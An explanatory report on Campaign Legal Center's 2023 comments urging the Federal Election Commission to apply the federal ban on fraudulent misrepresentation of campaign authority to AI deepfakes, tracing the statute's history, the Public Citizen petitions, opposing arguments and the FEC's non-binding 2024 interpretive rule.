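# Campaign Legal Center's comments to the Federal Election Commission on deceptive AI campaign ads

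## The law against impersonating a rival campaign, and the two petitions of 2023

Campaign Legal Center (CLC), a nonpartisan US nonprofit that litigates and lobbies on election and campaign finance law, filed comments with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in October 2023 on deepfakes in campaign advertising. A deepfake is realistic fabricated or altered audio, image or video of a person saying or doing something they never said or did. Federal law has barred candidates from impersonating rival campaigns since 1974. CLC and Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that joined the comments, asked for a regulation stating that this existing ban covers AI fakes. Their comments supported a petition from the consumer group Public Citizen. The FEC rejected the petition in September 2024 and instead issued a short, non-binding interpretation of the statute.

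Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the FEC, founded Campaign Legal Center (CLC), which has long pressed the agency to enforce the law more actively. CLC's 2018 press release *Resignation Leaves Nation's Only Election Watchdog on Life Support* called an FEC that functions and enforces the law "critical to a healthy democracy". Public Citizen, an advocacy group that also campaigns on money in politics, sent the FEC two petitions in 2023. Its president, Robert Weissman, and its lobbyist Craig Holman signed both.

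The FEC administers and enforces federal campaign finance law. The president nominates its six commissioners and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Most decisions, including adopting a regulation, require four votes, so neither party can act alone. In 2023 the commission had three Democrats and three Republicans.

### Origin and text of section 30124

The ban dates from Watergate. Before the 1972 Florida primary, saboteurs working for President Nixon's re-election mailed a letter on the stationery of Edmund Muskie, a Democratic candidate, that falsely accused two of his Democratic rivals of sexual misconduct. The Senate committee that investigated the campaign recommended that Congress "make it unlawful for any individual to fraudulently misrepresent" that he represents a federal candidate in order to interfere with an election. Two Republican FEC commissioners,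 Allen Dickerson and James Trainor, traced the statute to that recommendation in a 2021 enforcement opinion, which Public Citizen later attached to its second petition. The statute Congress enacted in 1974 was narrower than the committee's proposal, because it covered only candidates and the people who work for them.

That provision is now part (a) of 52 U.S.C. 30124 (section 30124). It bars candidates for federal office, their employees and their agents from fraudulently presenting themselves, or a committee or organisation they control, as "speaking or writing or otherwise acting for" another candidate or a political party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. It also bars them from knowingly joining a scheme to do so. In 2026, the U.S. Code's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* still had the wording of part (a) that Public Citizen quoted in 2023.

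The offence is pretending to speak with someone else's authority. A candidate commits it by sending out damaging letters and passing them off as an opponent's, but not by lying about the opponent under her own name, however serious the lie. The Federal Election Commission gave the example of the letters in an explanation it published in December 2002 with a revised version of the implementing regulation, 11 CFR 110.16. The regulation repeats the statute almost word for word.

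In the same explanation, the agency said that "damaging" includes actions and communications "intended to suppress votes for the candidate or party" whose identity the offender has assumed. The violation stands even if the victim wins the election. The FEC presumes harm from the nature of the communication, so nobody has to prove a financial loss. Later FEC texts narrowed the definition slightly. In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, the agency's Republican chairman in 2024 wrote that "damaging" *means* communications intended to suppress votes, whereas "includes" in the 2002 text leaves room for other kinds of damage.

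The FEC's interpretation of "fraudulently" has changed. In a 1993 case, it listed intent to deceive and the victim's justified reliance on the falsehood among the elements of fraud. By 2002 it had dropped the reliance requirement. Citing the Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *Neder v. United States*, it distinguished the offence from common-law fraud and concluded that statutes against schemes to defraud require no proof that anyone relied on the deception or suffered a loss. It still required intent to deceive, which became the deciding issue in several cases.

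Congress added part (b) in the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. Through the 1990s, the FEC had no power to act against people with no tie to any campaign who raised money in a candidate's name, and it had repeatedly asked Congress for that power. Part (b) applies to everyone, but only when they pose as acting for a candidate or party "for the purpose of soliciting contributions or donations". In one of the few court cases on it, a federal judge in Texas ruled in 2010 against the founder of a "Republican Victory Committee" that had raised nearly $50,000 while posing as an arm of the Republican Party. In a letter to the Justice Department, Campaign Legal Center (2024) reported two complaints it had filed under part (b) with the FEC that April, one against a political committee, Patriots for American Leadership, and its treasurer.

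The two parts leave a large gap. Neither applies when a super PAC, or any other outside group that no candidate controls, puts out a fake video of a candidate to turn voters against him, so long as the group does not ask for money in someone else's name. The Federal Election Commission's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), the interpretive rule that ended the proceeding, restates this division.

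### Enforcement before AI

Three cases show how the FEC read part (a) when the forgeries were on paper or on an ordinary website.

In the earliest case, from 1993, the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), which works to elect Republicans to the House, sent mailers that purported to come from a candidate and told constituents about his own wasteful spending in Washington. The FEC found no violation. Lee Goodman, a Republican commissioner, discussed the case in a 2018 policy statement that Public Citizen also attached to its petition. In his account, the mailer was a misrepresentation, but it was satire and lacked the intent to deceive. It also carried a disclaimer identifying who paid for it. The disclaimer was too small and inconspicuous to meet the legal requirements, but readers could tell from it, together with the NRCC's postmark and return address, who had really sent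 the mailer.

The Matta Tuchman case partly went the other way. In August 2000 the campaign of Gloria Matta Tuchman, a Republican running for a House seat in California, mailed a letter attacking her Democratic opponent, Loretta Sanchez. The letterhead and return address both read "Orange County DEMOCRATS". Three signatories called themselves "shocked and outraged" that Sanchez planned a fundraiser at the Playboy Mansion, and invited readers to take a look at Matta Tuchman. Only small print on the back of the envelope named the true sender. The FEC's lawyers thought that was enough and recommended dropping the charge. Four commissioners, including Weintraub and McDonald, disagreed. In their 2004 *Statement of Reasons*, they accepted that a disclaimer usually negates the intent to deceive, but held that it must be effective and that a typical reader would have missed this one. They distinguished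 the NRCC mailer because its text was plainly satirical and its disclaimer sat directly below the message.

The Federal Election Commission's *MUR #5089*, the agency's summary of the case, records a 4-2 vote to find "reason to believe" that the campaign had broken the law, a preliminary finding that permits an investigation. The commission then voted 6-0 to take no further action, and nobody paid a penalty. Weintraub and colleagues explained that the case was old, the people involved had apparently left federal politics, and some of them might have misread the precedents to mean that any disclaimer at all would protect them. They also warned that such violations were "amongst the most egregious transgressions of our Act" and would be a top enforcement priority.

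The third case arose from the 2012 race for California's 1st congressional district, where an anonymous-looking website attacked Sam Aanestad, an oral surgeon and Republican candidate. News & Review's *Web of deceit* reported his charge that the campaign of Doug LaMalfa, a fellow Republican, was behind it. In the Lassen County Times (2012), Aanestad's camp also alleged that LaMalfa's campaign manager had built the site and falsely attributed it to another candidate in the race. The FEC found no violation in 2014. In the passage that Cooksey quotes, the agency reasoned that because the site damaged Aanestad, it would have broken the law only if it had posed as Aanestad's own work, which it did not. Under the wording of part (a), the candidate who is impersonated must also be the one who is damaged, so the provision does not cover a smear in a third person's name.

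Deepfakes only partly fit these precedents. A fake video showing an opponent saying things the opponent never said resembles the forged letter in the FEC's 2002 example. But rules from the same year require a candidate's television ad to include a statement in which the candidate identifies herself and says she approved the ad. Viewers of a lawful attack ad therefore learn whose ad it is, even if every word the opponent speaks in it is synthetic. Goodman thought an accurate sponsor disclaimer created "a strong presumption" against misrepresentation, which only an explicit false claim of identity could overcome.

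He was writing about fundraising under part (b), though the agency's lawyers had given disclaimers similar weight there. Starting in August 2013, the NRCC put up about 35 websites with titles such as "Ann Kirkpatrick for Congress." The sites attacked the candidates they named, and nearly all asked for donations to the NRCC. The Federal Election Commission's *First General Counsel's Report* on the sites recommended finding no fraudulent solicitation, because the disclaimers at the bottom of each page met the legal requirements. CLC had filed one of the three linked complaints, over the use of candidates' names in the sites' titles. The lawyers recommended acting against the NRCC under the separate rule on that use of names.

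### The petition of May 2023 and the June deadlock

Anyone may petition the FEC to write or change a regulation. The commission first votes on whether to publish a "notice of availability", which invites comments on the petition. It then decides whether to open a rulemaking, the process of public notice and comment that can end in a regulation with the force of law.

The FEC received the first petition on 16 May 2023. Public Citizen's *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against 'Fraudulent Misrepresentation'* asked the agency to specify "in regulation or guidance" that section 30124 applies when candidates or their agents misrepresent opponents through deliberately false AI content. It gave the example of a fake video of an opponent accepting a bribe, released too close to an election for voters to learn the truth. Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new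 petition* (2023) reported that in April the Republican National Committee had answered President Biden's re-election announcement with an AI-generated video of a dystopian second term, though it disclosed how it had made the images.

On 22 June the commissioners split 3-3 along party lines over whether to invite comments. The Federal Election Commission's *FEC discusses petition for rulemaking* (2023) reported that the notice did not get the required four votes.

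The Republicans made the technical objection that the petition cited the statute but named no regulation to amend. They also questioned the FEC's authority. Dickerson told the meeting that the agency's jurisdiction covered only a campaign that "fraudulently misrepresents itself as acting on behalf of" another candidate or party (Gersony, 2023, *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content in political ads*). He also said he fully supported the agency's request that Congress expand that jurisdiction.

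Doubt about the agency's authority did not run strictly along party lines. Dara Lindenbaum, the Democratic chair, called herself "skeptical" that the FEC could regulate AI under existing law, according to Inside Political Law, but voted to publish the petition in the hope of useful comments. Ellen Weintraub, another Democrat, took no position on jurisdiction and pointed out that commenters often address that question. The tie left the legal question unresolved and prevented public comment on it. Weissman called the outcome "a shocking failure even for a notoriously feckless agency" in a statement carried by Common Dreams.

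### The second petition and the call for comments

Public Citizen tried again three weeks later, on 13 July, and easily fixed the technical defect. Its *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against "Fraudulent Misrepresentation"* (2023) named 11 CFR 110.16(a) as the provision to amend. The amendment would state that the law's restrictions and penalties apply if candidates or their agents fraudulently misrepresent other candidates or parties through deliberately false AI-generated content, in ads or other communications. The only exception would be for a communication that clearly and conspicuously discloses that AI generated the content and that it does not represent real events. Parody would also stay lawful, because it does not aim to deceive, and so would the ordinary use of AI in campaign work.

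The second petition argued for the FEC's authority, which the first had only asserted. Public Citizen reasoned that whoever makes a deepfake of an opponent speaks "for" that opponent, since the true speaker is the rival campaign and the audience believes it is hearing the candidate. On this reading the fraud is in the clip itself, whereas the FEC's precedents had looked for it in the attribution of the whole communication. The two approaches call for different remedies. Under the petition an AI disclosure removes the deception, while in the NRCC case a notice of who had sent the mailer helped to do so. Public Citizen did not explain how to treat an ad with an accurate sponsor disclaimer but no AI disclosure, the most likely form for a deepfake in a candidate's television ad. It attached two commissioners' opinions as evidence that the FEC already enforced this law, but they did not help it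 on this point, since both treat misrepresentation as a matter of the sponsor's identity.

In July, 27 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the FEC urging it to move forward. On 10 August the commission voted 6-0 to take comments, which did not commit any commissioner to supporting a rule. Dickerson voted yes but repeated that the matter belonged to Congress, and spoke of "serious First Amendment concerns lurking in the background". In its notice of 16 August, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2023), the commission said it would not consider the merits until the comment period closed on 16 October.

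The FEC received more than 2,000 comments from members of Congress, party committees, advocacy groups and individual citizens. Public Citizen conceded in its comment of 11 October that no rule under section 30124 could cover deepfakes by outside groups. The Republican National Committee argued in a comment filed on the last day that the statute is not a general ban on false statements in campaigns. CLC took the opposing side in a comment filed the same day.

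## What CLC argued in October 2023

Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy (2023) filed their joint comment as a five-page letter. It is the only CLC filing that Cooksey cites in his 2024 statement on the proceeding.

### The harm to voters

CLC began by noting that candidates, parties and outside groups spend billions of dollars on political messages each election, and that voters must judge which messages are credible and what motivates the people paying for them. It argued that a convincing fake can mislead voters about who is speaking, what that person said, or whether an event happened. CLC added that candidates would struggle to get their own messages across. It also warned, without offering evidence, that voters who could no longer trust what they saw might give up on elections.

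CLC cited two incidents from 2023 to show that the problem was "not merely theoretical". In June, the presidential campaign of Florida governor Ron DeSantis posted AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, a public health official whom many conservatives disliked for his part in the response to COVID-19. Truthout's *FEC Faces Calls to Regulate Deceptive AI in Campaign Ads*, which carries reporting by the research group OpenSecrets, says the fakes appeared next to genuine photographs of the two men. In the other incident, on the eve of the first round of Chicago's mayoral election in February, a Twitter account calling itself Chicago Lakefront News posted a recording in which a clone of candidate Paul Vallas's voice played down police brutality. Thousands of people shared it before the platform took it down. Vallas won the most votes in that round and lost the April run-off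 by four points, but he did not blame the recording.

Neither incident is a clear breach of section 30124. The Chicago race was local, which put it outside the FEC's authority, and the account was anonymous. The Fauci images came from a federal candidate's campaign, but the campaign posted them on its own account, so viewers had no reason to think Trump was the source. CLC used both incidents to show the harm but did not analyze either under the statute.

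Witnesses disputed how much deepfakes influence voters at the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's hearing *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023), held less than three weeks before CLC filed. Ari Cohn of the think tank TechFreedom cited a study of a fake video of Senator Elizabeth Warren, which found deepfakes no more likely to sway people than other doctored media. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cited a RAND study of more than 2,500 people, in which between about a third and a half took a deepfake for real. Both findings can be true, since older kinds of fakery fool people too. CLC's legal argument did not depend on AI being uniquely persuasive, so it was compatible with either finding.

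### The legal argument

CLC's central claim was based on part (a) of section 30124, which it said "is not limited to specific tools or methods of communication". On this reading, a candidate who fraudulently speaks for a rival on a damaging matter breaks the law whether she uses AI, Photoshop or a voice actor. CLC wrote that such a use of AI "would therefore appear to fit squarely within" the existing ban.

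The opponents raised few objections to the point about tools, but they disputed which conduct the ban covers. CLC's wording on that question shifted over the course of the letter. It first paraphrased the statute accurately, writing that a candidate may not misrepresent that she or her committee is speaking for another candidate. In the next sentence, it wrote that a candidate may not misrepresent "that another candidate is speaking". Later, it described the rule it wanted as covering AI content that "fraudulently misrepresents what another candidate says or does". An attack ad that openly names its sponsor and contains a fabricated clip of the opponent fits the last description but arguably not the first. CLC gave no argument for the change.

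CLC also used the Republican commissioners' own words to argue for a rule, which could not pass without at least one Republican vote. In an enforcement case against Representative Garbarino, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor had criticised the FEC for failing to explain an unrelated exception in campaign finance law, and had written that people deserve fair notice of the limits "prior to civil enforcement—not after". In a case about the group Heritage Action for America, the same three had objected to making rules after the fact through enforcement. CLC argued that the petition gave them the chance to write the rule first. This could persuade a commissioner who thought the statute might cover deepfakes, but one who thought it did not could give fair notice simply by saying so.

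CLC also urged the FEC not to "wait and see" while Congress debated AI. But Dara Lindenbaum, the FEC's chair, told OpenSecrets that a new rule would probably not take effect during the 2024 presidential election. She said a campaign could get a faster answer by asking for an advisory opinion, which the FEC would have to issue within 60 days of a complete request.

On the First Amendment, CLC argued that voters have a recognised interest in assessing political messages, and that nobody has a competing right to defraud them. It supported the first claim with court decisions, including the Supreme Court's in *Buckley v. Valeo* and *McConnell v. FEC*, but the second with only a magazine article by the election law scholar Richard Hasen. Five days earlier, Public Citizen (2023) had cited stronger authority, a 2003 Supreme Court decision that held that "the First Amendment does not shield fraud".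 Public Citizen also addressed *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 case that CLC left out, in which a plurality of the court treated true speech as the remedy for false speech. It argued that this remedy fails against a deepfake because the victim can only deny what voters believe they saw and heard.

Both groups relied on the word "fraud", and Cohn objected to it at the hearing. He told the senators that fraud generally requires someone to have relied on the deception and suffered a loss, and that a law presuming both punishes something other than fraud. The FEC had stopped requiring reliance under section 30124 in 2002, so his point concerned the Constitution more than the agency's reading of the statute. In a related comment of 6 November, the ACLU (2023), the civil liberties organisation, wanted the FEC to establish intent to deceive in each case and objected that Public Citizen appeared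 to presume intent from the use of a deepfake. CLC took no position on how to prove intent.

CLC did not want to ban AI from campaign ads, which it thought would exceed the FEC's authority and probably violate the Constitution. It supported the exception in Public Citizen's petition for clearly disclosed AI content, which it called a safe harbour. The Institute for Free Speech (2024), a nonprofit that opposes restrictions on political speech, replied that many campaigns would refuse to add the disclosure because it would weaken their message, leaving the FEC to decide which unlabelled ads were damaging and which were parody. The ACLU wanted parody exempt from any labelling requirement, since a label may spoil the joke. Public Citizen's proposal allowed for parody, but CLC did not mention it in its letter.

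### The gaps CLC conceded, and Potter's requests to the Senate

CLC acknowledged that part (a) does not cover super PACs and other outside groups, and that the word "damaging" excludes fakes that disrupt the running of an election without hurting any one candidate. It called these "unacceptably large gaps" and accepted that only Congress, not an FEC rule, could close them. It noted that the FEC had asked Congress in December 2022 to extend the ban to everyone and to remove the word "damaging".

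CLC's president had already taken that request to the Senate on 27 September. Potter (2023), in *Statement of Trevor Potter*, described the proposed FEC rule as "relatively straightforward and simple" but "also narrow", and asked Congress for three new laws. One would amend section 30124 along the lines the FEC had been recommending since 2004. Another would ban the use of AI for electoral fraud or manipulation, because some of the worst fakes, such as false information about where and when to vote, might not depict a candidate. The third would require a notice on ads that AI had materially altered or created.

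Potter also had doubts about leaving enforcement to the FEC, whose process he called "often gridlocked and slow". The agency had taken more than a decade to update its disclaimer rules for online ads. He suggested criminal penalties, which the Justice Department would enforce, and a right for candidates targeted by deepfakes to go straight to federal court.

The notice requirement was the easiest of the three proposals to attack. Neil Chilson, a researcher at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity, told the committee that phone cameras and editing software already use AI, so cautious lawyers would put the notice on almost every ad. Cohn added that voters learn nothing from a label that appears on everything. In response, Potter relied on the word "materially" to limit the requirement, but he and his organisation did not keep to a narrow test. His written testimony extended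 the notice to content "otherwise influenced by the use of AI". The summary in Campaign Legal Center's *CLC’s Trevor Potter Testifies at Senate Hearing on AI in Elections* (2023) went further by including content *disseminated* with AI's help, which could cover ordinary ads that a platform's software delivers.

### Who is speaking, and what the rival said

The petition's main opponents did not defend deepfakes. The Washington law firm Holtzman Vogel told the FEC that opposing the petition did not mean approving of such ads, and that "not everything that seems wrong or immoral is prohibited by that statute". The firm and the Republican National Committee read part (a) as a ban on lying about who is behind a message. On their reading, the statute does not cover a candidate who invents something her opponent said, because that is a lie about the opponent. Dickerson took the same view at the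 FEC's August meeting, saying it would be "news to many" that the agency could police lies candidates tell about each other.

The Institute for Free Speech took up the argument in a late comment on 31 January 2024. Its example of a violation was an ad that one candidate's campaign presents as the work of another's. If a campaign runs a fabricated clip in its own ad, the Institute argued, the victim's remedy is a defamation suit. To win, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Institute thought a deliberate deepfake might meet that test, and saw no role for the FEC in deciding whether it did.

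The Institute also argued that Public Citizen's reading would make the law too vague. The FEC had never needed to settle what counts as "damaging" in earlier cases, because it had decided them by who was speaking. Without that limit, the Institute argued, the FEC would have to separate lawful from unlawful speech almost entirely by whether it was "damaging". The Institute's two examples were weaker than this general argument. The first was a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, but a super PAC supporting him had released it, and part (a) does not apply to super PACs. The second was a January 2024 robocall in which a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The Institute doubted that the FEC could tell whether this damaged Biden, who had not campaigned there and was not on the ballot. But an independent write-in campaign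 was seeking votes for him, and the FEC's 2002 explanation had already counted messages meant to suppress a candidate's votes as damaging.

Opinion on the FEC's authority split largely by party. The Democratic National Committee and 51 Democratic members of Congress sided with Public Citizen. But the ACLU, a nonpartisan civil liberties group, read the statute much as the Republicans did. It gave the example of a candidate's ad containing a fake video of an opponent who appears to condone police brutality. If the ad is properly labelled, viewers may doubt that the video is accurate, but they know whose ad it is. The ACLU concluded that the statute would seldom cover AI-generated speech.

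CLC's letter barely addresses this objection. It does not discuss how a sponsor disclaimer affects a claim under part (a) or cite any of the FEC's past decisions on that part. Public Citizen answered the objection directly. Suppose candidate Jones posts a deepfake of candidate Smith saying that the sun revolves around the earth. Viewers know that Jones posted it but still believe they are hearing Smith, so naming Jones does not cure the deception, though disclosing that the clip is fake does. Public Citizen found some support in Lee Goodman's 2018 policy statement, in which he accepted that a false claim of identity in a message's text can defeat an otherwise adequate disclaimer. Public Citizen added that the FEC would have to rule only on whether the footage was genuine, not on Smith's real opinions.

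Potter came closer to an answer at the hearing than CLC did in its letter. When Senator Jeff Merkley asked which tactics broke existing law, Potter said that a completely fabricated image and statement would, but an unflattering, distorted photograph or a mischaracterisation of an opponent's position would not. He later explained to Senator Jon Ossoff that with fabrication, "you are falsifying the speaker". A candidate who misdescribes her opponent is exercising her own right to speak, but generating the opponent's voice manufactures someone else's speech. Potter considered misleading edits of real recordings lawful because the person did say the words.

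That line is workable, but Potter was telling Ossoff what the Constitution would let Congress prohibit, not what section 30124 means. When Merkley asked about current law, Potter said a made-up quotation "possibly could be" a violation even if no AI was involved. If so, the FEC could investigate an ordinary printed attack ad over a false quote, which is close to the power Dickerson found implausible.

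The text of part (a) partly supports each side. It forbids a candidate to misrepresent *himself* as speaking for another. The forger of the Muskie letter never claimed to represent Muskie; he concealed his identity and let readers assume the letter came from Muskie's campaign. If the ban covers that kind of silent impersonation, as everyone agreed, it also covers a deepfake whose maker hides. But a sponsor who puts her own name on the ad has not misrepresented herself in the same way, and the objectors had the better reading of that case. CLC's preferred name for the offence, "fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority", also supports their reading.

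### Four cases

In the easiest case, Jones's staff clone Smith's voice and send out a recorded call, apparently from Smith's campaign, telling her supporters that she has withdrawn. This violates part (a), which binds Jones's staff, because the call poses as Smith's own, is meant to take votes from her, and shows an intent to deceive through its false attribution. Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic and Election Law Clinic (2023), which supported the petition, gave a modern version of Watergate in which a Nixon aide could place an online ad with an AI-generated Muskie professing support for Cuba's government. The ACLU and the Institute for Free Speech accepted that impersonating a rival campaign is unlawful. The FEC later listed "AI-assisted media" beside forged signatures as a means of committing the offence. A new regulation would have given campaigns clearer warning here without changing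 the result.

Now Jones puts the cloned voice in a television ad. Smith appears to say that she will abolish Social Security, and the ad ends with Jones stating that he approved it. Part (a) still binds Jones and the ad is plainly damaging, so whether he violated it depends on whether he misrepresented himself as speaking for Smith. Potter and Public Citizen would find a violation unless the ad disclosed that the clip was fake, and the rule CLC described would also cover the ad. The Republican National Committee, Holtzman Vogel, the Institute and the ACLU would find no violation, because Jones identifies himself as the ad's source.

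The FEC's precedents favour the objectors. In the Matta Tuchman case, four commissioners required a disclaimer to be effective only in telling readers who had sent the letter, and Jones's statement does that. Even the Harvard clinics, which supported CLC, accepted that a disclaimer can negate intent to deceive. They thought a notice identifying the AI content would make a violation less likely, especially if it also named who had paid. The DeSantis campaign's images of Trump and Fauci belong with this case.

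A super PAC that runs the same ad breaks neither part of section 30124 unless it also tries to raise money by pretending to act for a candidate or party. For example, Never Back Down, a super PAC supporting DeSantis, had already used an AI version of Trump's voice to read an attack on Iowa's governor that Trump had posted on social media but never spoken. Potter noted that listeners could reasonably have taken it for a real recording if the group had not admitted using AI.

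CLC itself supplied the last case, a fake video of an election administrator telling voters that any past criminal conviction bars them from voting for life. CLC explained that section 30124 would not cover the video because it would not be "damaging" to any particular candidate. More basically, part (a) covers impersonation of candidates, parties and the people who work for them, and an election administrator is ordinarily none of these. The video would therefore remain lawful under section 30124 even if Congress removed the word "damaging" and extended the ban to everyone, as the FEC had asked. Prohibiting it would require something like the separate ban on AI-driven election fraud that Potter proposed. Cohn, who opposed most of Potter's proposals, told the senators that the government's interest is "at its most compelling" when it acts against falsehoods about how, where and whether people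 can vote.

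## The commissioners' split and the interpretive rule of September 2024

### The August draft and the September compromise

On 8 August 2024, almost ten months after comments closed, the FEC's three Republican commissioners moved to reject the petition. In *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)*, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor (2024) circulated a draft "notification of disposition", the document in which the agency formally answers a petition, and asked for a vote a week later. Common Dreams reported that Cooksey, by then the chairman, told Axios that month that the commission would propose no new rules in 2024.

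FEC regulations list five considerations for deciding on a petition: the agency's legal authority, policy, the merits of proceeding case by case, the need for new legislation, and agency resources. In their draft, the Republicans cited all five against Public Citizen's petition. They wrote that the FEC had neither the authority to adopt the rule nor the technical expertise to design one, that they saw "little evidence of significant harms", and that only Congress could make the change.

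The Republicans addressed CLC's central argument in one sentence of the draft, writing that ads which "distort or even fabricate statements or actions of another candidate" are generally lawful if a proper disclaimer identifies their true source. Had the commission adopted that sentence, its official position would have been that Jones could legally run the television ad in which he plays a cloned recording of Smith and then says he approved the message.

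The draft had three sponsors and needed four votes. The commission postponed it on 15 August and again on 29 August, according to the agenda on the FEC's *September 19, 2024 open meeting* (2024) page. On 10 September two of its sponsors, Dickerson and Trainor, joined the Democrats Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard in proposing to replace it with a much shorter refusal and a separate interpretive rule (an agency's published reading of existing law, which creates no new duties). In *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)*, Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues (2024) asked for a 19 September vote on the interpretive rule, and the FEC (2024) published both drafts the day they submitted them. Cooksey did not sponsor the compromise but later voted for it.

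### The votes of 19 September

Press accounts of the meeting give two different results, 3-1 and 5-1, because the commission voted more than once. Torchinsky and Roberts (2024), two lawyers at Holtzman Vogel, the firm that had opposed the petition, give the fullest account in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. They write that the commissioners first voted 3-1 against opening a rulemaking, with two abstentions, and then approved the notification of disposition and the interpretive rule, each by 5-1.

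The two who abstained were almost certainly Lindenbaum and Broussard, though Torchinsky and Roberts do not name them. Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes* reported that those two declined to support the petition, that Ellen Weintraub supported it, and that the Republicans spoke strongly against it. The 5-1 vote on the notification disposed of the petition, which the 3-1 vote could not have done because the FEC needs four votes to act.

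Weintraub cast the only vote against the interpretive rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024). One commissioner also opposed the notification, presumably Weintraub, who issued a statement criticizing it. The FEC's press release on the meeting (2024) recorded both approvals without vote counts.

### The notification of disposition

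In the notification, the Federal Election Commission answered Public Citizen by declining to start a rulemaking "at this time" and promising to apply section 30124 to specific technologies "on a case-by-case basis". Its reasons were that the decision was within its discretion and that the statute "is technology neutral and applies on its face to all means" of committing the fraud it describes.

The main text of the adopted rule omits the Republicans' other reasons. The five considerations appear only in a footnote, and the sentence about fabricated statements was removed. The FEC as a whole therefore never found that it lacked authority to adopt the petition's rule, and never declared that a sponsor disclaimer makes a deepfake lawful.

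The FEC's stated reason, that the statute is technology-neutral, addresses only the easier half of the petition. If the statute already covers every technology, a rule confirming that it covers AI would add little. But Public Citizen had also asked the FEC to treat a fabricated clip of an opponent as a form of misrepresentation. Technological neutrality has no bearing on that request, because a hired impressionist raises the same problem as a voice clone.

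### The interpretive rule

The interpretive rule took effect on 26 September 2024, 40 days before the presidential election. Its wording was almost identical to that of the 10 September draft. The Federal Election Commission said that section 30124 and its regulation apply "irrespective of the technology used", and that the legal question is whether a person fraudulently presents himself as acting for another candidate or party.

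In one respect the FEC went further than Public Citizen had asked. The petition sought to amend only the regulation that binds candidates and their agents, while the interpretive rule also covers part (b), the ban on raising money in someone else's name. The rule makes clear that this ban applies to anyone who uses AI to clone a senator's voice and ask for donations on the senator's behalf, even someone with no tie to a campaign.

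The rule has little legal force. By its own terms, it "does not bind the Commission or any members of the general public" and creates no rights or duties. It describes only the course the FEC "intends to follow". The FEC can penalise a campaign for breaking the statute but not for breaking the interpretive rule, and later commissioners could abandon the interpretation without asking for public comment. According to Torchinsky and Roberts, Cooksey warned reporters at the meeting not to mistake it for a new restriction.

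CLC got the first thing it had argued for, an official statement that the ban applies whatever tools a campaign uses. The petition's opponents had hardly disputed this. Before the vote, Trainor wrote in the Washington Examiner (*Artificial intelligence is free speech, let's treat it that way*, 2024) that the FEC prosecutes this kind of fraud and would continue to "where AI is used to effectuate the fraud".

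CLC got neither a regulation with the force of law nor the safe harbour for clearly disclosed AI content. The FEC quoted Public Citizen's proposed exception in the notification but did not adopt or discuss it. A campaign that labels a synthetic clip can still argue that the label shows it did not intend to deceive, but the agency has not assured it that the label is enough. Omitting the label does not in itself break any federal campaign finance rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024), a briefing for Congress, confirms that the two actions require no additional disclaimers on political ads.

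The FEC also left open whether a candidate may run a deepfake of an opponent in an ad under her own name, though readers of the rule disagreed about how open the question was. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) treated it as undecided and left to future cases. Holtzman Vogel's client newsletter, *In Compliance* (2024), said that the rule kept the FEC's existing interpretation and rejected the extension to deepfakes that Public Citizen wanted.

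The Regulatory Review's reading is closer to the text. The FEC rejected the petition, but it did not declare such ads lawful, and it had removed the sentence that would have done so. But Holtzman Vogel has a point about the direction, because the FEC framed the question as the objectors had, by asking whose authority the sponsor claims. A lawyer for Smith could still argue that the cloned voice is the "AI-assisted media" that accomplishes the fraud, but she would have to explain how Jones had presented himself as acting for Smith in an ad that he openly approved.

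### Cooksey's four reasons

The reasoning that the commission left out reappeared in Chairman Cooksey's concurrence, which represents only his views. He gave four reasons for rejecting the petition and considered each sufficient on its own.

His main reason was that the FEC lacked authority. It may make only rules necessary to carry out the Federal Election Campaign Act, which does not ban campaign fraud in general. In his view, a deepfake of an opponent goes "well beyond the statute's terms" and is closer to defamation, which state courts handle. The FEC's earlier cases support his view, but less firmly than he suggested. Neither the 1993 satirical mailer nor the website in the LaMalfa case realistically fabricated an opponent's speech, and both court decisions he cited concerned requests for money.

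Cooksey also argued that bills in Congress to regulate deceptive AI in campaigns showed that the FEC did not yet have the power to do so. The bills are weak evidence for this, because two of those he named, one on faked recordings of candidates' voices and the other on deceptive AI audio and video, would bind any person, whereas section 30124(a) binds only candidates and their agents. CLC told the FEC that existing law already reached candidates and that Congress needed to close the gap for outside groups, and these positions are consistent. Cooksey himself accepted that section 30124 prohibits AI fakes that meet its terms, so the FEC had authority to write at least that much into a regulation. His objection was a good reason to refuse the petition's wording, but a poorer one for refusing to open a rulemaking, since the commission could have narrowed the wording there.

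Cooksey also argued that the FEC had no technical staff to design AI rules and had not yet handled any enforcement cases or advisory opinions involving AI. He called the dangers "for the most part, theoretical", whereas CLC had called them "not merely theoretical". Both descriptions were defensible in September 2024. CLC had cited actual examples of fakes, though not a clear violation of section 30124, and Cooksey was right that the FEC had no cases of its own to learn from.

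He also relied on voluntary measures by technology companies, such as watermarks and AI detectors, and on the fact that careful viewers could still spot many fakes. That second argument was bound to weaken as the tools improved, and one of his historical examples also undermines it. In 1950 the staff of Senator Joseph McCarthy circulated a composite photograph that appeared to show Senator Millard Tydings talking with a former leader of the American Communist Party. People quickly recognised it as a fake, but Tydings still lost his seat, although nobody can say how many votes the picture changed.

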